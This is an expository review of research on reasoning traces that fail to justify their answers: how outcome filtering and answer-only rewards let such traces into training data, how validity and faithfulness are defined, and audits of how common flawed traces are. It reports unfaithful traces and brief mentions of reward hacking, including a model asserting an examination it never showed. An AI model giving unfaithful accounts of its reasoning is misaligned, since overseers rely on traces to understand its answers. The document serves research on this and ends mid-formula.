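# Training on reasoning that does not justify its answer: how common it is and what it does to a model

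## Reasoning traces and how models are trained on them

A reasoning trace is the text that a language model writes between reading a question and giving its answer. Researchers also call it a chain of thought or a rationale. Suppose the question is "A box holds 6 eggs. Ana buys 4 boxes and breaks 5 eggs. How many whole eggs does she have?" A good trace would be "Four boxes of 6 eggs hold 24 eggs. Taking away the 5 broken ones leaves 19", followed by the answer 19. Models do better on many kinds of problems when they have learned to write a trace first, so developers now train them on very large numbers of traces.

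A mismatched trace does not justify the answer it accompanies, even if that answer is correct. For the egg question, whose answer is 19, the trace might be "4 times 6 is 26, and 26 minus 5 is 19", where both steps are false but the errors cancel. It might be a sound calculation of how far a train travels in three hours, attached to the egg question by a bug in a data script. A writer who had already seen the answer might offer "The answer must be 19, since Ana bought eggs and broke some of them", which only repeats the question. Or the trace might contain a plan to put down any plausible number, followed by the correct 19. A valid trace has correct steps that together establish the answer to the question asked.

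### Where a model meets traces

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers adjust the model's parameters so that it gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next in an enormous body of text. This text includes worked solutions, forum answers and commented code, which nobody grades. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a base model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens from plain web pages and e-books. These included so much mathematics and code that the model had already seen "a significant volume of reasoning trace data" before any training aimed at reasoning. Some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

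The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers choose example texts and train the model further to reproduce them. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, divide the traces in these examples into those written by people, those printed by search algorithms as a record of their steps, and those generated by other language models. Traces written by people can be poor. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, found that a crowdsourced set of explanations for multiple-choice questions contained the same sentence about rivers and valleys more than 400 times, and "This word was most relevant" more than 150 times.

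Fine-tuning traces may also be edited, rather than raw records of how a person or model worked through a problem. DeepSeek began fine-tuning its R1 model on a few thousand edited traces. An earlier model generated them, annotators rewrote some in a conversational first-person style, a second model rewrote others to match, and people checked the result. DeepSeek says its motive was mainly "product-driven", because users find a first-person train of thought more engaging.

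Distillation is supervised fine-tuning in which a weaker model, the student, learns to reproduce traces generated by a stronger model, the teacher. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models, which outperformed the ordinary instruction-following versions of the same models. The student learns only from the teacher's text, not from the computation that produced it, and that text includes any bad traces that quality control missed.

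In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training examples. It attempts a question many times, a program scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way from a pretrained base model, without fine-tuning it first, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. For R1, DeepSeek alternated fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, lists the stages in order: a small initial fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, a second fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, and a final round of reinforcement learning on all kinds of tasks.

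*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still treats this pipeline as the de facto reference for training reasoning models by reinforcement learning. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that OpenAI hid the raw traces of its o1 model and showed users at most a cleaned-up summary. The argument here therefore relies on R1 more than it should on any one model.

### What the training loss teaches

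Fine-tuning on traces, whether a person, a teacher model or the model itself wrote them, comes down to one formula. Call the question q, the trace r and the answer a. Training pushes down a number, the loss, which for a single example is

L(q, r, a) = −log p(r | q) − log p(a | q, r)

Here p(r | q) is the probability the model assigns to the trace given the question, and p(a | q, r) is the probability it assigns to the answer given the question and the trace. A negative logarithm is zero when the probability is 1 and grows as the probability shrinks, so lowering the loss means raising the probability of the example text. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) writes the same loss as the negative log probability of the trace and answer together, which the chain rule of probability splits into these two terms.

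The first term teaches the model what sort of trace to write for this sort of question, and the second teaches it which answer to give after the question and trace. Neither term depends on whether r establishes a. If the egg question is paired with the calculation about the train, the first term trains the model to write a train calculation when asked about eggs, and the second trains it to say 19 afterwards. A model can lower the second term by working out 19 from the question and ignoring the trace, or by learning some regularity that links traces of this kind to answers of this kind, if the data contains one. The formula does not determine which of these happens, and much of the experimental literature is an attempt to find out.

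The two terms also differ greatly in size. The loss on a text is a sum over its tokens, and traces are long, so by token count nearly all of the training is in how to write traces. If a trace has 2,000 tokens and its answer has 10, the answer makes up about 0.5% of the trained tokens. Real traces are often longer. The samples in R1's second fine-tuning averaged 5,355 tokens, and the mathematical ones averaged 6,094, of which a 10-token answer would make up 0.16%. R1's samples also include a written-up solution after the trace, so the part outside the trace is larger than the bare answer.

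The number of tokens is only a rough guide to their influence, though. A token the model already gives a probability of 0.99 adds about 0.01 to the loss, while one at 0.05 adds about 3. After a valid trace that ends "leaves 19", the model is almost certain of the answer 19, so the second term adds almost nothing to training. After the paragraph about the train, the model gives 19 a low probability, at least until it can get the answer from the question alone. The answer tokens therefore matter more in a mismatched example than in a sound one, even though they are still ten among two thousand.

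### Keeping whatever ends in the right answer

Before training on a reasoning trace, developers mostly check only its answer. In the standard procedure, called outcome filtering, they sample a trace and an answer from a model, compare the answer with a known correct one, and keep the whole sample if the two agree. This can let through traces that don't justify their answers, which would be rare in training data if developers checked every trace.

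STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, is an early and influential example. Zelikman and colleagues started with GPT-J, a pretrained model of 6 billion parameters, a large set of questions with answers but no traces, and about ten worked examples to put in the prompt. The model wrote a trace and an answer for every question. They discarded the samples with wrong answers, fine-tuned the original GPT-J on the rest, and used the improved model to write the next round of traces, repeating until accuracy stopped rising. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge, this basic loop reached 68.8%, against 60.0% for the same model fine-tuned on answers alone, although it trained on only 69.7% of the questions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the figures were 10.1% and 5.8%. (A fuller version of STaR also had the model write traces with the correct answer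 in view.)

The method rests on a stated assumption that traces leading to correct answers are better than traces leading to wrong ones. On average that is surely true, but some traces reach the correct answer through poor reasoning, and a filter that checks only the final answer keeps them. The paper's appendix includes a few examples. Asked what a small dog is likely to be barking up after a squirrel runs home, the model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded that the answer was a tree. In another case, from a run in which some training prompts contained the answer as a hint, the model reasoned that a man waiting for his wife to arrive from France would be at an airport, then answered "train station", which was the option marked correct.

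More mismatched samples pass the filter when the right answer is easier to reach by luck. As an invented example, suppose a model properly works out half of a set of questions, and on the other half writes empty reasoning and guesses. With five options, it guesses right on a fifth of that half, so out of 100 questions the filter keeps 60 samples, of which 10, or one in six, are mismatched. With two options, it keeps 75, and one in three is mismatched. When the answer is a free-form number, lucky guesses nearly disappear, though errors can still cancel out. Zelikman and colleagues saw the same pattern. In their arithmetic task, a wrong trace almost always produced a wrong answer. They name yes-or-no questions as a setting that yields many poor traces, and call filtering out bad reasoning there an open problem. They also report that sampling with more randomness to collect more traces made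 correct answers with incorrect reasoning much more common and the resulting models worse.

Reinforcement learning with a reward for the answer alone is close kin to this filter. Write a* for the known correct answer, and let 1(a = a*) be 1 when the model's answer matches it and 0 otherwise. The direction in which training should move the parameters to raise the expected number of correct answers is then

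∇J = Σ E[ 1(a = a*) · ∇ log p(r, a | q) ]

with the sum running over questions and the expectation over the model's own samples. The last factor is the gradient of the same log probability that appears in the fine-tuning loss. The factor before it deletes every sample with a wrong answer, which is exactly what the filter does, and STaR's inventors accordingly describe their loop as an approximation to this kind of reinforcement learning.

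DeepSeek's version adds a comparison within a group. R1-Zero produced 16 outputs for each question, and each output could earn one reward for a correct answer and another for putting the trace and the answer in the required format. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then gives each output an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and all 16 outputs have the right format, each correct output gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an output gets the same advantage, so false steps in a rewarded trace are reinforced as much as true ones. As Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) observe in *Beyond Semantics*, incorrect traces that reach correct answers are treated exactly like correct traces.

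The choice of questions also depends on whether their answers can be checked. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning data for R1 included 26,000 mathematics questions but no proofs, because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct. It also included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, where a blind guess is right between an eighth and a quarter of the time.

So neither STaR's filter nor R1-Zero's reward checks the steps. When DeepSeek built the full R1, it did examine the traces, but mostly for things other than sound reasoning. It rewarded traces for staying in one language, threw out those with long paragraphs or blocks of code, and used a safety model to check them for harmful content. The partial exception is the second fine-tuning, which used about 600,000 reasoning samples, kept only if correct. Another model judged some of them, and in the published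 example of its instructions, a sample has to agree with a reference "in both reasoning process and final conclusion". The judge gives a single verdict on the whole sample, which is a looser test than checking each step.

In process supervision, people or a trained grading model give feedback on the individual steps of a trace. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) note in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* that the published recipes for R1 and Kimi k1.5, another prominent reasoning model, do not use process supervision. DeepSeek says it avoided the method because learned grading models invite reward hacking, where the model being trained finds outputs that score well without being good, and because retraining the grader to keep up takes a lot of resources.

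*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* argues that answer-only rewards can still encourage correct steps, and reports that the quality of the reasoning improved early in training. If valid traces end in the right answer 95% of the time and invalid ones 20% of the time, valid traces earn the reward nearly five times as often. This is a good reason to expect most rewarded traces to be decent on problems where luck plays little part, but not to expect bad ones to be rare on every kind of problem.

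### The two questions

Almost none of the procedures above measures how much of the training data is mismatched, so that has to be established first. The mismatch could affect a model's accuracy, but Valmeekam and colleagues point out that most studies showing gains from training on traces neither scored the traces nor tried deliberately wrong ones, so they do not show whether the gains come from the meaning of the text. It could also affect behaviour, since a trace may express an aim as well as a calculation, and a model could adopt that aim. Finally, even if accuracy is unchanged, the model's own traces could become less faithful, that is, less reliable as reports of what actually caused its answers. People read these traces to find out why a model gave an answer or took an action, which works only if the traces are faithful.

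## What it means for a trace to justify an answer

Someone who calls a trace good may mean any of four things. A trace is valid if its steps are correct and establish the answer, faithful if it reports what caused the answer, relevant if its steps concern the problem at hand, and useful if producing it makes a correct answer more likely. A reader can judge validity and relevance from the text. Judging faithfulness also requires knowing what happened inside the model, and measuring usefulness requires comparing the model's accuracy with and without traces.

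Researchers do not agree on names for these properties. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) sorts the published criteria into groundedness (a step agrees with the facts in the question), validity (it contains no error), coherence (earlier steps supply what it needs) and utility (it helps to reach the correct answer). It also finds that most papers use "faithfulness" to mean that the text is logically consistent with the question and with itself, while others use it to mean that the text accurately represents the model's internal process. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the word in the second, causal sense.

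### One sum, six traces

Suppose the question is 48 ÷ 4 + 5, so that the correct answer is 17.

| Trace | Answer | Valid | Relevant | Faithful | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 ÷ 4 = 12, and 12 + 5 = 17 | 17 | yes | yes | the text cannot settle it | no |
| 48 ÷ 4 = 13, and 13 + 4 = 17 | 17 | no | yes | possibly | yes |
| 6 × 3 = 18, and 18 − 1 = 17 | 17 | no | no | probably not | yes |
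| It is 17 because 17 is right | 17 | no | barely | possibly | yes |
| 48 ÷ 4 = 12, and 12 + 5 = 17, from a model that had memorised 17 | 17 | yes | yes | no, if memory alone produced the answer | no |
| 48 ÷ 4 = 12, and 12 + 5 = 17 | 18 | yes | yes | not as a full account | yes |

The trace with two cancelling errors is invalid but may well be faithful. If the model did get 13 from the division and then added 4, the trace accurately records its incorrect arithmetic.

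Every equation in the trace about 6 × 3 is true and the last one ends in 17, so the trace would pass a check of its arithmetic and final number. But it doesn't show why 48 ÷ 4 + 5 equals 17. Validity therefore requires relevance to the question. A trace can be faithful without being relevant, for example if the model misread the question as 6 × 3 − 1 and the trace accurately describes how it solved that problem.

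The argument "it is 17 because 17 is right" is logically valid, since every statement follows from itself. But it establishes nothing for a reader who starts with only the question. It could also be faithful, if the model had copied the 17 from an answer key.

The memorised case is defined by how the model got its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines memorisation as reproducing a previously seen sequence of tokens almost exactly, an ability that typically survives only small changes to the wording. One could test for it by asking for 52 ÷ 4 + 5 and checking whether the model still gets the sum right. Reading the trace would not help, because it is word for word the same as the first one in the table. The two are therefore identical as training examples, and a student model learns the same thing from both. A trace is mismatched if it does not fit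 its answer, and unfaithful if it does not reflect how the model that wrote it reached that answer.

The last trace in the table is valid, but its answer contradicts it, so the pair is mismatched. This is the only one of the table's four mismatched samples that outcome filtering would throw out.

### Usefulness and reliance

A trace can be useful whatever it contains. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest thinking of a trace as a "prompt augmentation", extra text PA that raises the model's chance of solving a task T:

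P(model solves T, given T + PA) > P(model solves T, given T alone)

This inequality can hold even if PA makes no sense to a person. Puduppully and colleagues, for instance, found that partly scrambled traces, none of them valid, could still work better than no trace. But a valid trace is useless on a problem that the model would have solved without it.

Lee and Hockenmaier describe a way to score how much one trace helps. Train a model g to predict the answer a from the question q and the trace r, and another model g′ to predict it from the question alone. The score is

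log g(a | q, r) − log g′(a | q)

Suppose g′ gives the answer 17 a probability of 0.2, and g gives it 0.9 after the correct derivation. The score is log 4.5, or about 1.5. After "it is 17 because 17 is right", g might give 17 a probability of 0.99, for a score of about 1.6. The circular trace scores higher because the score measures how well a model can predict the answer when given the trace. A model that has to write the circular trace itself must already have the answer, so writing the trace doesn't help it find the answer.

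Reliance, the degree to which the answer changes when the trace changes, is a separate property, and a model can rely on its traces without benefiting from them. Lanham and colleagues cut a 175-billion-parameter model's traces short at various points and recorded how often its answer changed. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from Chinese civil service exams, traces raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, yet the model relied on them more than in any of the seven other tasks except algebra word problems. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best ending for a passage, traces lowered accuracy from 71% to 66%, but reliance was about the same as on MMLU, a large set of exam questions where traces raised accuracy.

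Reliance is evidence about faithfulness but does not settle it, because an answer might depend both on the trace and on something the trace leaves out, such as a hint in the prompt.

### Cases near the boundary

A polished proof usually leaves out how its author found it. Suppose a textbook proves that 7x comes within any chosen distance ε of 14 if x is close enough to 2. The proof takes x within ε/7 of 2, then checks that 7x is within ε of 14. The author probably found ε/7 by working backwards from the conclusion, which the proof doesn't show. The proof still justifies the result, so it is not mismatched, even though it is a poor record of the discovery. Kambhampati and colleagues likewise distinguish the raw tokens a model produces before its answer from explanations written afterwards. They point out that people write such explanations to teach or convince, and that these may reveal little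 about the original process.

A trace may also make an error and correct it, as in "48 ÷ 4 is 13. No, 4 × 13 is 52, so it must be 12, and 12 + 5 is 17." The sensible rule is to ignore steps that are explicitly withdrawn, so this trace is not mismatched, although a literal reading of the requirement that all steps be correct would exclude it. If the trace went from 13 to 12 without the correction, the false step would stand and the trace would be mismatched. Some model judges look for the first erroneous step, according to Lee and Hockenmaier, and such a judge could fail even the original trace at its first step.

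Explanations can be more or less incomplete, and there is no sharp line between gaps that make a trace mismatched and gaps that don't. An incomplete trace is mismatched if the missing step is the whole difficulty, as when a proof declares its one hard inequality obvious, but not if the intended reader can fill the gap with routine steps. "A quarter of 48 is 12, so the answer is 17" leaves out an addition that anyone can supply. Lee and Hockenmaier would call a step after such a gap valid, because it still follows from what came before, but incoherent, because the trace leaves out something the step depends on. They admit that coherence is subjective. Two research groups annotated explanations from the same science dataset, and only one of them considered "A part of something is present in that something" a necessary step.

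The definition is harder to apply to value judgements, because several answers may be defensible and no trace can establish that one of them is correct. Suppose someone asks whether to tell a friend that his business plan is bad. One trace might support telling him, on the grounds that he is about to spend his savings on it, while another might support keeping quiet, on the grounds that he has already signed the lease and needs encouragement. Each trace justifies its answer if its facts are right and its reasons support the conclusion. If a data script swapped the two answers, neither trace would justify the answer it was paired with. For questions like this, justifying an answer means supporting it, and a trace need not rule out the alternatives.

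### Checking a trace by program

For some artificial problems, a program can decide whether a trace is valid. Puduppully and colleagues use iGSM, a generator of school-style word problems that records every quantity in a problem and which other quantities it depends on. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the small intestine), each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs are in a salt marsh.

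All arithmetic in iGSM is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 23. The marsh has 18 + 3 = 21 manatees, so each manatee has 21 salivary glands. Each manatee has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, or 16 modulo 23. The marsh has 21 × 16 = 336 organs, or 14 modulo 23.

A trace defines these quantities one at a time and gives each a one-letter name. The program then makes four checks:

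1. Every name the trace uses has an earlier definition.
2. Every step uses exactly the inputs that the problem prescribes.
3. Every calculation is right modulo 23.
4. The trace ends by defining the quantity in the question.

Writing 21 × 16 = 15 would fail the arithmetic check. Adding manatees to ilea instead of glands to ilea would fail the input check, even though there are 21 glands and 21 manatees, so the total is the same. A trace for another problem fails because it refers to quantities that are not in this problem.

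The program is stricter than most human markers. In one trace it rejected, a model calculated that a national park had 15 animals instead of 6. Another park had 5 more zebra paddocks than the first park had animals, and the final answer depended only on that difference, so the error cancelled out and the answer was correct. A reader who checked only the equations would have missed the error, because the model had chosen the wrong inputs.

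The program is also lenient in that it does not check how a step combines its inputs. One trace counted the bones in an anteater enclosure by multiplying the number of crocodiles by the bones in a lizard and the number of lizards by the bones in a crocodile. It passed because it used all the right quantities and made no arithmetic errors, but it gave 22 bones instead of 20. The program compares the model's stated answer with the true one separately, so it would also accept a correct derivation of 17 followed by the answer 18.

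### Judging ordinary language

"A quarter of 48 is a dozen, and five more makes 17" is a valid trace for the sum above. To verify it, a program would have to interpret "a dozen" as 12 and "a quarter of" as division by 4. Most traces are much harder to verify. Lee and Hockenmaier note that rule-based checking suits problems whose solutions form a graph of definite quantities or facts, and may not extend to common sense or to mathematics beyond simple word problems. Traces can also be long. Kambhampati and colleagues say that DeepSeek's R1 can write pages of text even on small problems, and they see no clear way to verify whether its traces are sound.

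A person, a model trained to grade steps, or a general language model with instructions therefore has to judge whether the trace justifies the answer. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) gives its judge a rubric with separate marks from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, utility, coherence and factuality. Separate marks prevent a strength in one quality from hiding a weakness in another, although a judge can still get each mark wrong.

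Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to build a reference set for faithfulness in *FaithCoT-Bench*. They define a trace as unfaithful if it does not reflect the model's internal reasoning process. Since nobody can observe that process, two experts looked for outward signs of unfaithfulness in over 1,000 traces from four models and grouped them into two types. In post-hoc reasoning, the steps rationalise an answer that was already fixed. One sign is a long argument for the chosen option that neglects the others. In a spurious reasoning chain, the steps look coherent but have no causal connection to the question or the answer. Signs of this include skipped steps, irrelevant justifications and unexplained reversals.

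These rules give mixed results on the six traces for 17. The trace with cancelling errors can pass as faithful, because the annotators' instructions allow for factual and logical mistakes. The trace about 6 × 3 is unfaithful because it is irrelevant, and the circular one because it is confident without giving grounds. The derivation from a model that had memorised 17 would pass, because nothing in the text reveals the memorisation, but it is unfaithful under the benchmark's own definition. In practice, the labels seem to depend on relevance and coherence at least as much as on what caused the answer. The post-hoc heading is also open to doubt, because a trace written after the conclusion was fixed may still be faithful, as Lanham and colleagues point out. For example, a model might divide and add internally, reach 17, and then write out exactly those steps.

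One published label shows how hard it is to judge whether a trace justifies its answer. A model had to say what "coma" originally stood for. It wrote that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep, concluded that it did not stand for any phrase, and chose the correct option. The annotators marked the trace unfaithful because they thought it reversed its earlier reasoning without explanation, although all the steps seem to support the same conclusion. The two expert annotators' final labels agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 81 to 97 depending on the subject, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But they had first discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not resolve.

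With those reservations, the labels suggest that correctness and faithfulness vary separately. Of 790 traces with correct answers, the annotators called 185 unfaithful, and of 393 with wrong answers, they called 189 faithful. Automatic judges reproduced the labels only moderately well. Shen and colleagues scored them by F1, which has a maximum of 100 and combines the share of unfaithful traces that a judge finds with the share of the traces it flags that are unfaithful. A language model judging whole traces scored between 41.6 and 79.2, depending on the subject and on which model had written the traces.

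### Are traces thoughts?

Kambhampati and colleagues object to calling a model's traces reasoning or thinking, and prefer the neutral term "derivational trace". Models learn from human writing, so their traces resemble human scratch work, including words like "hmm" and "wait a minute", whether or not those words serve the same function as they do for people. DeepSeek had highlighted an "aha moment" in R1's traces. When a person says "aha", it can mark a sudden change of internal state. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that a model has no such state, and that the only difference after "aha" is one more token in the text it reads.

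That argument is a little hasty, because a model does a great deal of computation before it chooses each token, and something in that computation could have changed just before the "aha". But the word alone is no evidence of such a change, and that is all they need to show. They also worry about users. In a study by members of the same group, people who saw a model's traces, or summaries of them, became more likely to accept its wrong answers. They make an exception for tool calls, the commands a model sends to other software, because these must mean something outside the model.

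None of this prevents us from checking validity. A program can check whether 48 ÷ 4 + 5 = 17 follows from the two steps before it, because that does not depend on anybody having thought those steps. The objectors themselves say that their main question is whether the prompt and the trace lead to the solution in a logically interpretable way, rather than whether the reasoning resembles a human's, and they rely on experiments that check traces mechanically.

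The objection has more force against faithfulness. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that a trace can have a readable meaning, but think this meaning may be a coincidence, left over from similar explanations in the training data, with no matching computation inside the model. Showing that a trace is valid does not answer this, and an invalid trace does not prove them right, since the model may still have done useful reasoning internally, as Puduppully and colleagues say of their own results. To find out what caused an answer, researchers have to change the trace, the question or the training data and see what happens to the answer.

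## How common such traces are in training data

Nobody appears to have published a figure for the share of mismatched traces in a whole training corpus. *RATIONALYST* (2024) came close, with a search for written explanations in The Pile, a large public collection of pretraining text. But the search covered only documents of under 2,000 tokens that resembled existing reasoning datasets, and its filter aimed to make 95% of the surviving explanations accurate, even if that meant finding fewer. About 65,000 survived. Because the search was designed to collect good explanations that were easy to find, its results can't show how many bad ones The Pile contains.

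Most of the available evidence comes from audits in which researchers have a model solve mathematics problems, set aside the solutions with correct answers, and count how many of those contain a wrong step. Outcome filtering would keep these solutions, so the audits are a reasonable guide to fine-tuning data that developers filtered by answer and to the samples that earn a reward in reinforcement learning, but a poor guide to web pages and textbooks. They also cannot detect swapped traces, because they examine a model's own samples before any data script could have mixed them up.

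### What developers check and disclose

OpenThoughts, a project that publishes its training data, shows how such data is usually checked. One of its sets has 114,000 questions, including 89,000 in mathematics and 20,000 in coding, with traces from DeepSeek's R1. According to *OpenThoughts* (2025), the project compared mathematical answers with reference answers, ran unit tests (short programs that check whether code returns the right output) on the code, and dropped the traces that failed. A later set of about a million examples included 600,000 verified samples from another public dataset and 200,000 unverified ones, so even the answers went unchecked in roughly a fifth of it.

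Chat data is harder to check, since a request for advice has no reference answer. Nvidia's Nemotron Post-Training Dataset v2 includes 545,844 English chat records marked as containing reasoning. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) reports that researchers preparing these records for an experiment found 428 with a trace that had no end marker and another 256 with no trace, together about one record in 800. A script can find these faults, but it cannot find a trace that argues for a different reply from the one that follows it.

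More thorough checks are difficult because these datasets are so large. *Effectiveness of Chain-of-Thought in Distilling Reasoning Capability from Large Language Models* (2025) describes the CoT-Collection, a set of 1.84 million explanations for 1,060 tasks, which OpenAI's Codex model helped to produce. One person working full-time would need about 15 years to read them all at one minute each.

Reference answers can be wrong too. The training questions in *RREDCoT* (2026) come from open-rs, a public set of 7,000 mathematics problems drawn from other datasets. A manual inspection found "an error rate of 15", presumably meaning 15%. Almost all the questions that looked easy but were labelled "Hard" and had no worked solution had the wrong reference answer, which may be why models had found them hard. When the reference answer is wrong, outcome filtering discards every sound derivation and keeps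 only samples that reach the false answer, none of which can be valid. A developer who picks questions that models usually fail will therefore select a disproportionate number with wrong reference answers.

### Explanations that people wrote

Some human explanations explain very little, so they are not a clean baseline. The crowdsourced set that Zelikman and colleagues examined contains hundreds of copies of one sentence about rivers and valleys, although a count of repeated sentences is not an error rate.

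People can also be sincerely wrong about their own reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study that asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had any effect.

A shopper who praised the knit of the chosen pair gave an unfaithful explanation. It was also false, because no pair had a better knit. But an unfaithful explanation can still be valid, so the experiment doesn't show how common mismatched traces are.

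### Correct answers with wrong steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured how often model-written solutions with correct answers contained major mistakes. Human raters checked 200 such solutions from each model to grade-school problems from GSM8K. They counted a step as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the correct solution.

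In a model the researchers trained with STaR's method, 19.8% of these solutions contained a major mistake, averaged over raters. The figure would be 7.9% if two raters had to agree and 31.7% if one was enough. The rate was 11.4% for a model trained on GSM8K's human-written solutions, though that is the model's error rate, not that of the people who wrote the solutions. Both models got more than a fifth of the final answers wrong, which would be poor for a current model, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

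The most careful audit since then is *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), by the Qwen team at Alibaba. The team collected solutions from 12 open models to problems at several levels of difficulty, and recruited people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise to find the first wrong step, if any, in each solution.

| Problem set | Level | Correct-answer solutions | Share with a wrong step |
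|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | grade school | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH | competition | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | olympiad | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | olympiad | 500 | 51.8% |

The rate rose with difficulty for all the models, and no model was much worse than the rest. Errors included false calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts, and missing justifications that affected the solution's validity. The annotators found the work hard even with reference solutions. The team kept a solution only if three annotators, out of at most five, agreed on it, and discarded about 30% of all solutions for lack of agreement. If the discard rate was the same for correct-answer solutions to Omni-MATH, the share of those solutions with errors, counting the discarded ones, could be anywhere from 36%, if all the discarded solutions were sound, to 66%, if none were. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025),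 in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, later had people annotate correct-answer solutions from a single Qwen model and found the same rise with difficulty.

In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model, Qwen3-32B, to check the reasoning in solutions that earn rewards in reinforcement learning. On DAPO-Math, a set of training problems, it flagged flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of the solutions with correct answers from three models. They then trained a Qwen model with a reward for the answer alone. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the flagged share of its solutions with correct answers stayed at around 30%.

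That is a little odd, because the same paper shows that flawed solutions are most common on problems a model seldom gets right, and an improving model should have fewer of those. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the reward reinforcing flawed solutions as strongly as sound ones. But a judge that wrongly flags a fixed proportion of sound solutions would also produce a floor in the measured rate of flawed solutions that training could not remove. They report that many of the judges they tested were too critical, objecting to things like unsimplified fractions.

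A stricter definition gives fewer false alarms. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) counted a step only if it was clearly illogical, the stated argument depended on it, and the model did not admit it was a leap. They used 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult American university competition, and left out questions whose answers were easy to guess, such as yes-or-no questions. A language model screened correct solutions from six models, and people reviewed everything it flagged.

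One problem, for example, asks for which positive integers n there are positive integers a, b and c with 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model from Anthropic, tried one combination for n = 2 and saw that it failed. It then claimed a "careful examination of the constraints" and concluded that only n = 1 works. The answer is correct, but the trace contains no argument for it. Such shortcuts were about 17 percentage points less common in models trained to write long traces than in ordinary chat models. They also clustered on certain problems. When the researchers sampled new solutions to problems that had produced a shortcut, 65% contained one, compared with a baseline of 18.8%. The researchers regard their rates as lower bounds.

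Newer models still produce flawed traces. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran Nemotron 3 Super, a recent Nvidia model, 64 times on each of the 30 problems in AIME 2026. A panel of language models found at least one defect it rated worse than neutral in 877 of the 1,920 traces, or 46%. That count covers traces with both right and wrong answers and includes defects the panel called minor, so it cannot be compared with the ProcessBench rates.

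Outside mathematics, there is less evidence, and the judges disagree more. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-V3.2 as a teacher to write traces for questions from American medical licensing exams. A language model judged that 17.3% of the teacher's steps on 1,273 test questions contained a factual error. A clinician who reviewed 150 steps from three models, without knowing which model wrote each step, flagged 2.4% of the teacher's. Jiang and colleagues warn against reading the language model's percentages as estimates of prevalence. The clinician's figure is also imprecise, because at about fifty steps per model, 2.4% is a single step.

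The difference is larger when counted per trace, because a trace has many steps. If a trace has seven steps and errors occur independently, an error rate of 2.4% per step means that 16% of traces contain an error, and a rate of 17.3% means that 74% do. Errors in real traces tend to cluster, which would lower both figures, but the rate per trace can still be much higher than the rate per step.

A program can check the traces for artificial problems, so no judge is needed. Puduppully and colleagues trained a small model only on valid traces for iGSM problems of up to 15 operations, then checked its traces with their program. On problems of that size, correct answers and valid traces nearly always occurred together. On problems of 23 operations, 31.6% of the correct answers had invalid traces. More than half of those traces had correct form and arithmetic and were invalid only because they used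 the wrong inputs. A model trained only on valid traces can therefore still produce many mismatched traces on problems harder than those it was trained on, and developers often want new traces for such problems.

### What the audits count as an error

These rates would differ even if every judge were perfect, because the papers grade flaws differently. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) instructs its judge to fail a solution for any invalid or unsupported step and lists skipped steps as a flaw, so a terse but sound proof could fail. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) uses one grade for solutions whose answer depends on a flaw and another for solutions whose flaws don't affect the answer.

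Long traces are also harder to judge because the model may abandon some of its steps. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) examines wrong steps that played no part in the final answer. In 40% of these cases the model had dropped that approach and tried another, in 33.3% it had explicitly checked and corrected the step, and in 10% it had rejected the assumption behind it. ProcessBench stops at the first wrong step, so it would count all of these traces as flawed. This matters less for its own solutions, which average between five and nine steps, than it would for pages of trial and error from a model like R1.

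### Why a check on the answer lets them through

The rates above are high partly because of simple arithmetic. Suppose a share d of a model's samples derive the answer and are correct with probability p, while the rest guess and are correct with probability g. Among the samples with correct answers, the share that guessed is

(1 − d)g / (dp + (1 − d)g)

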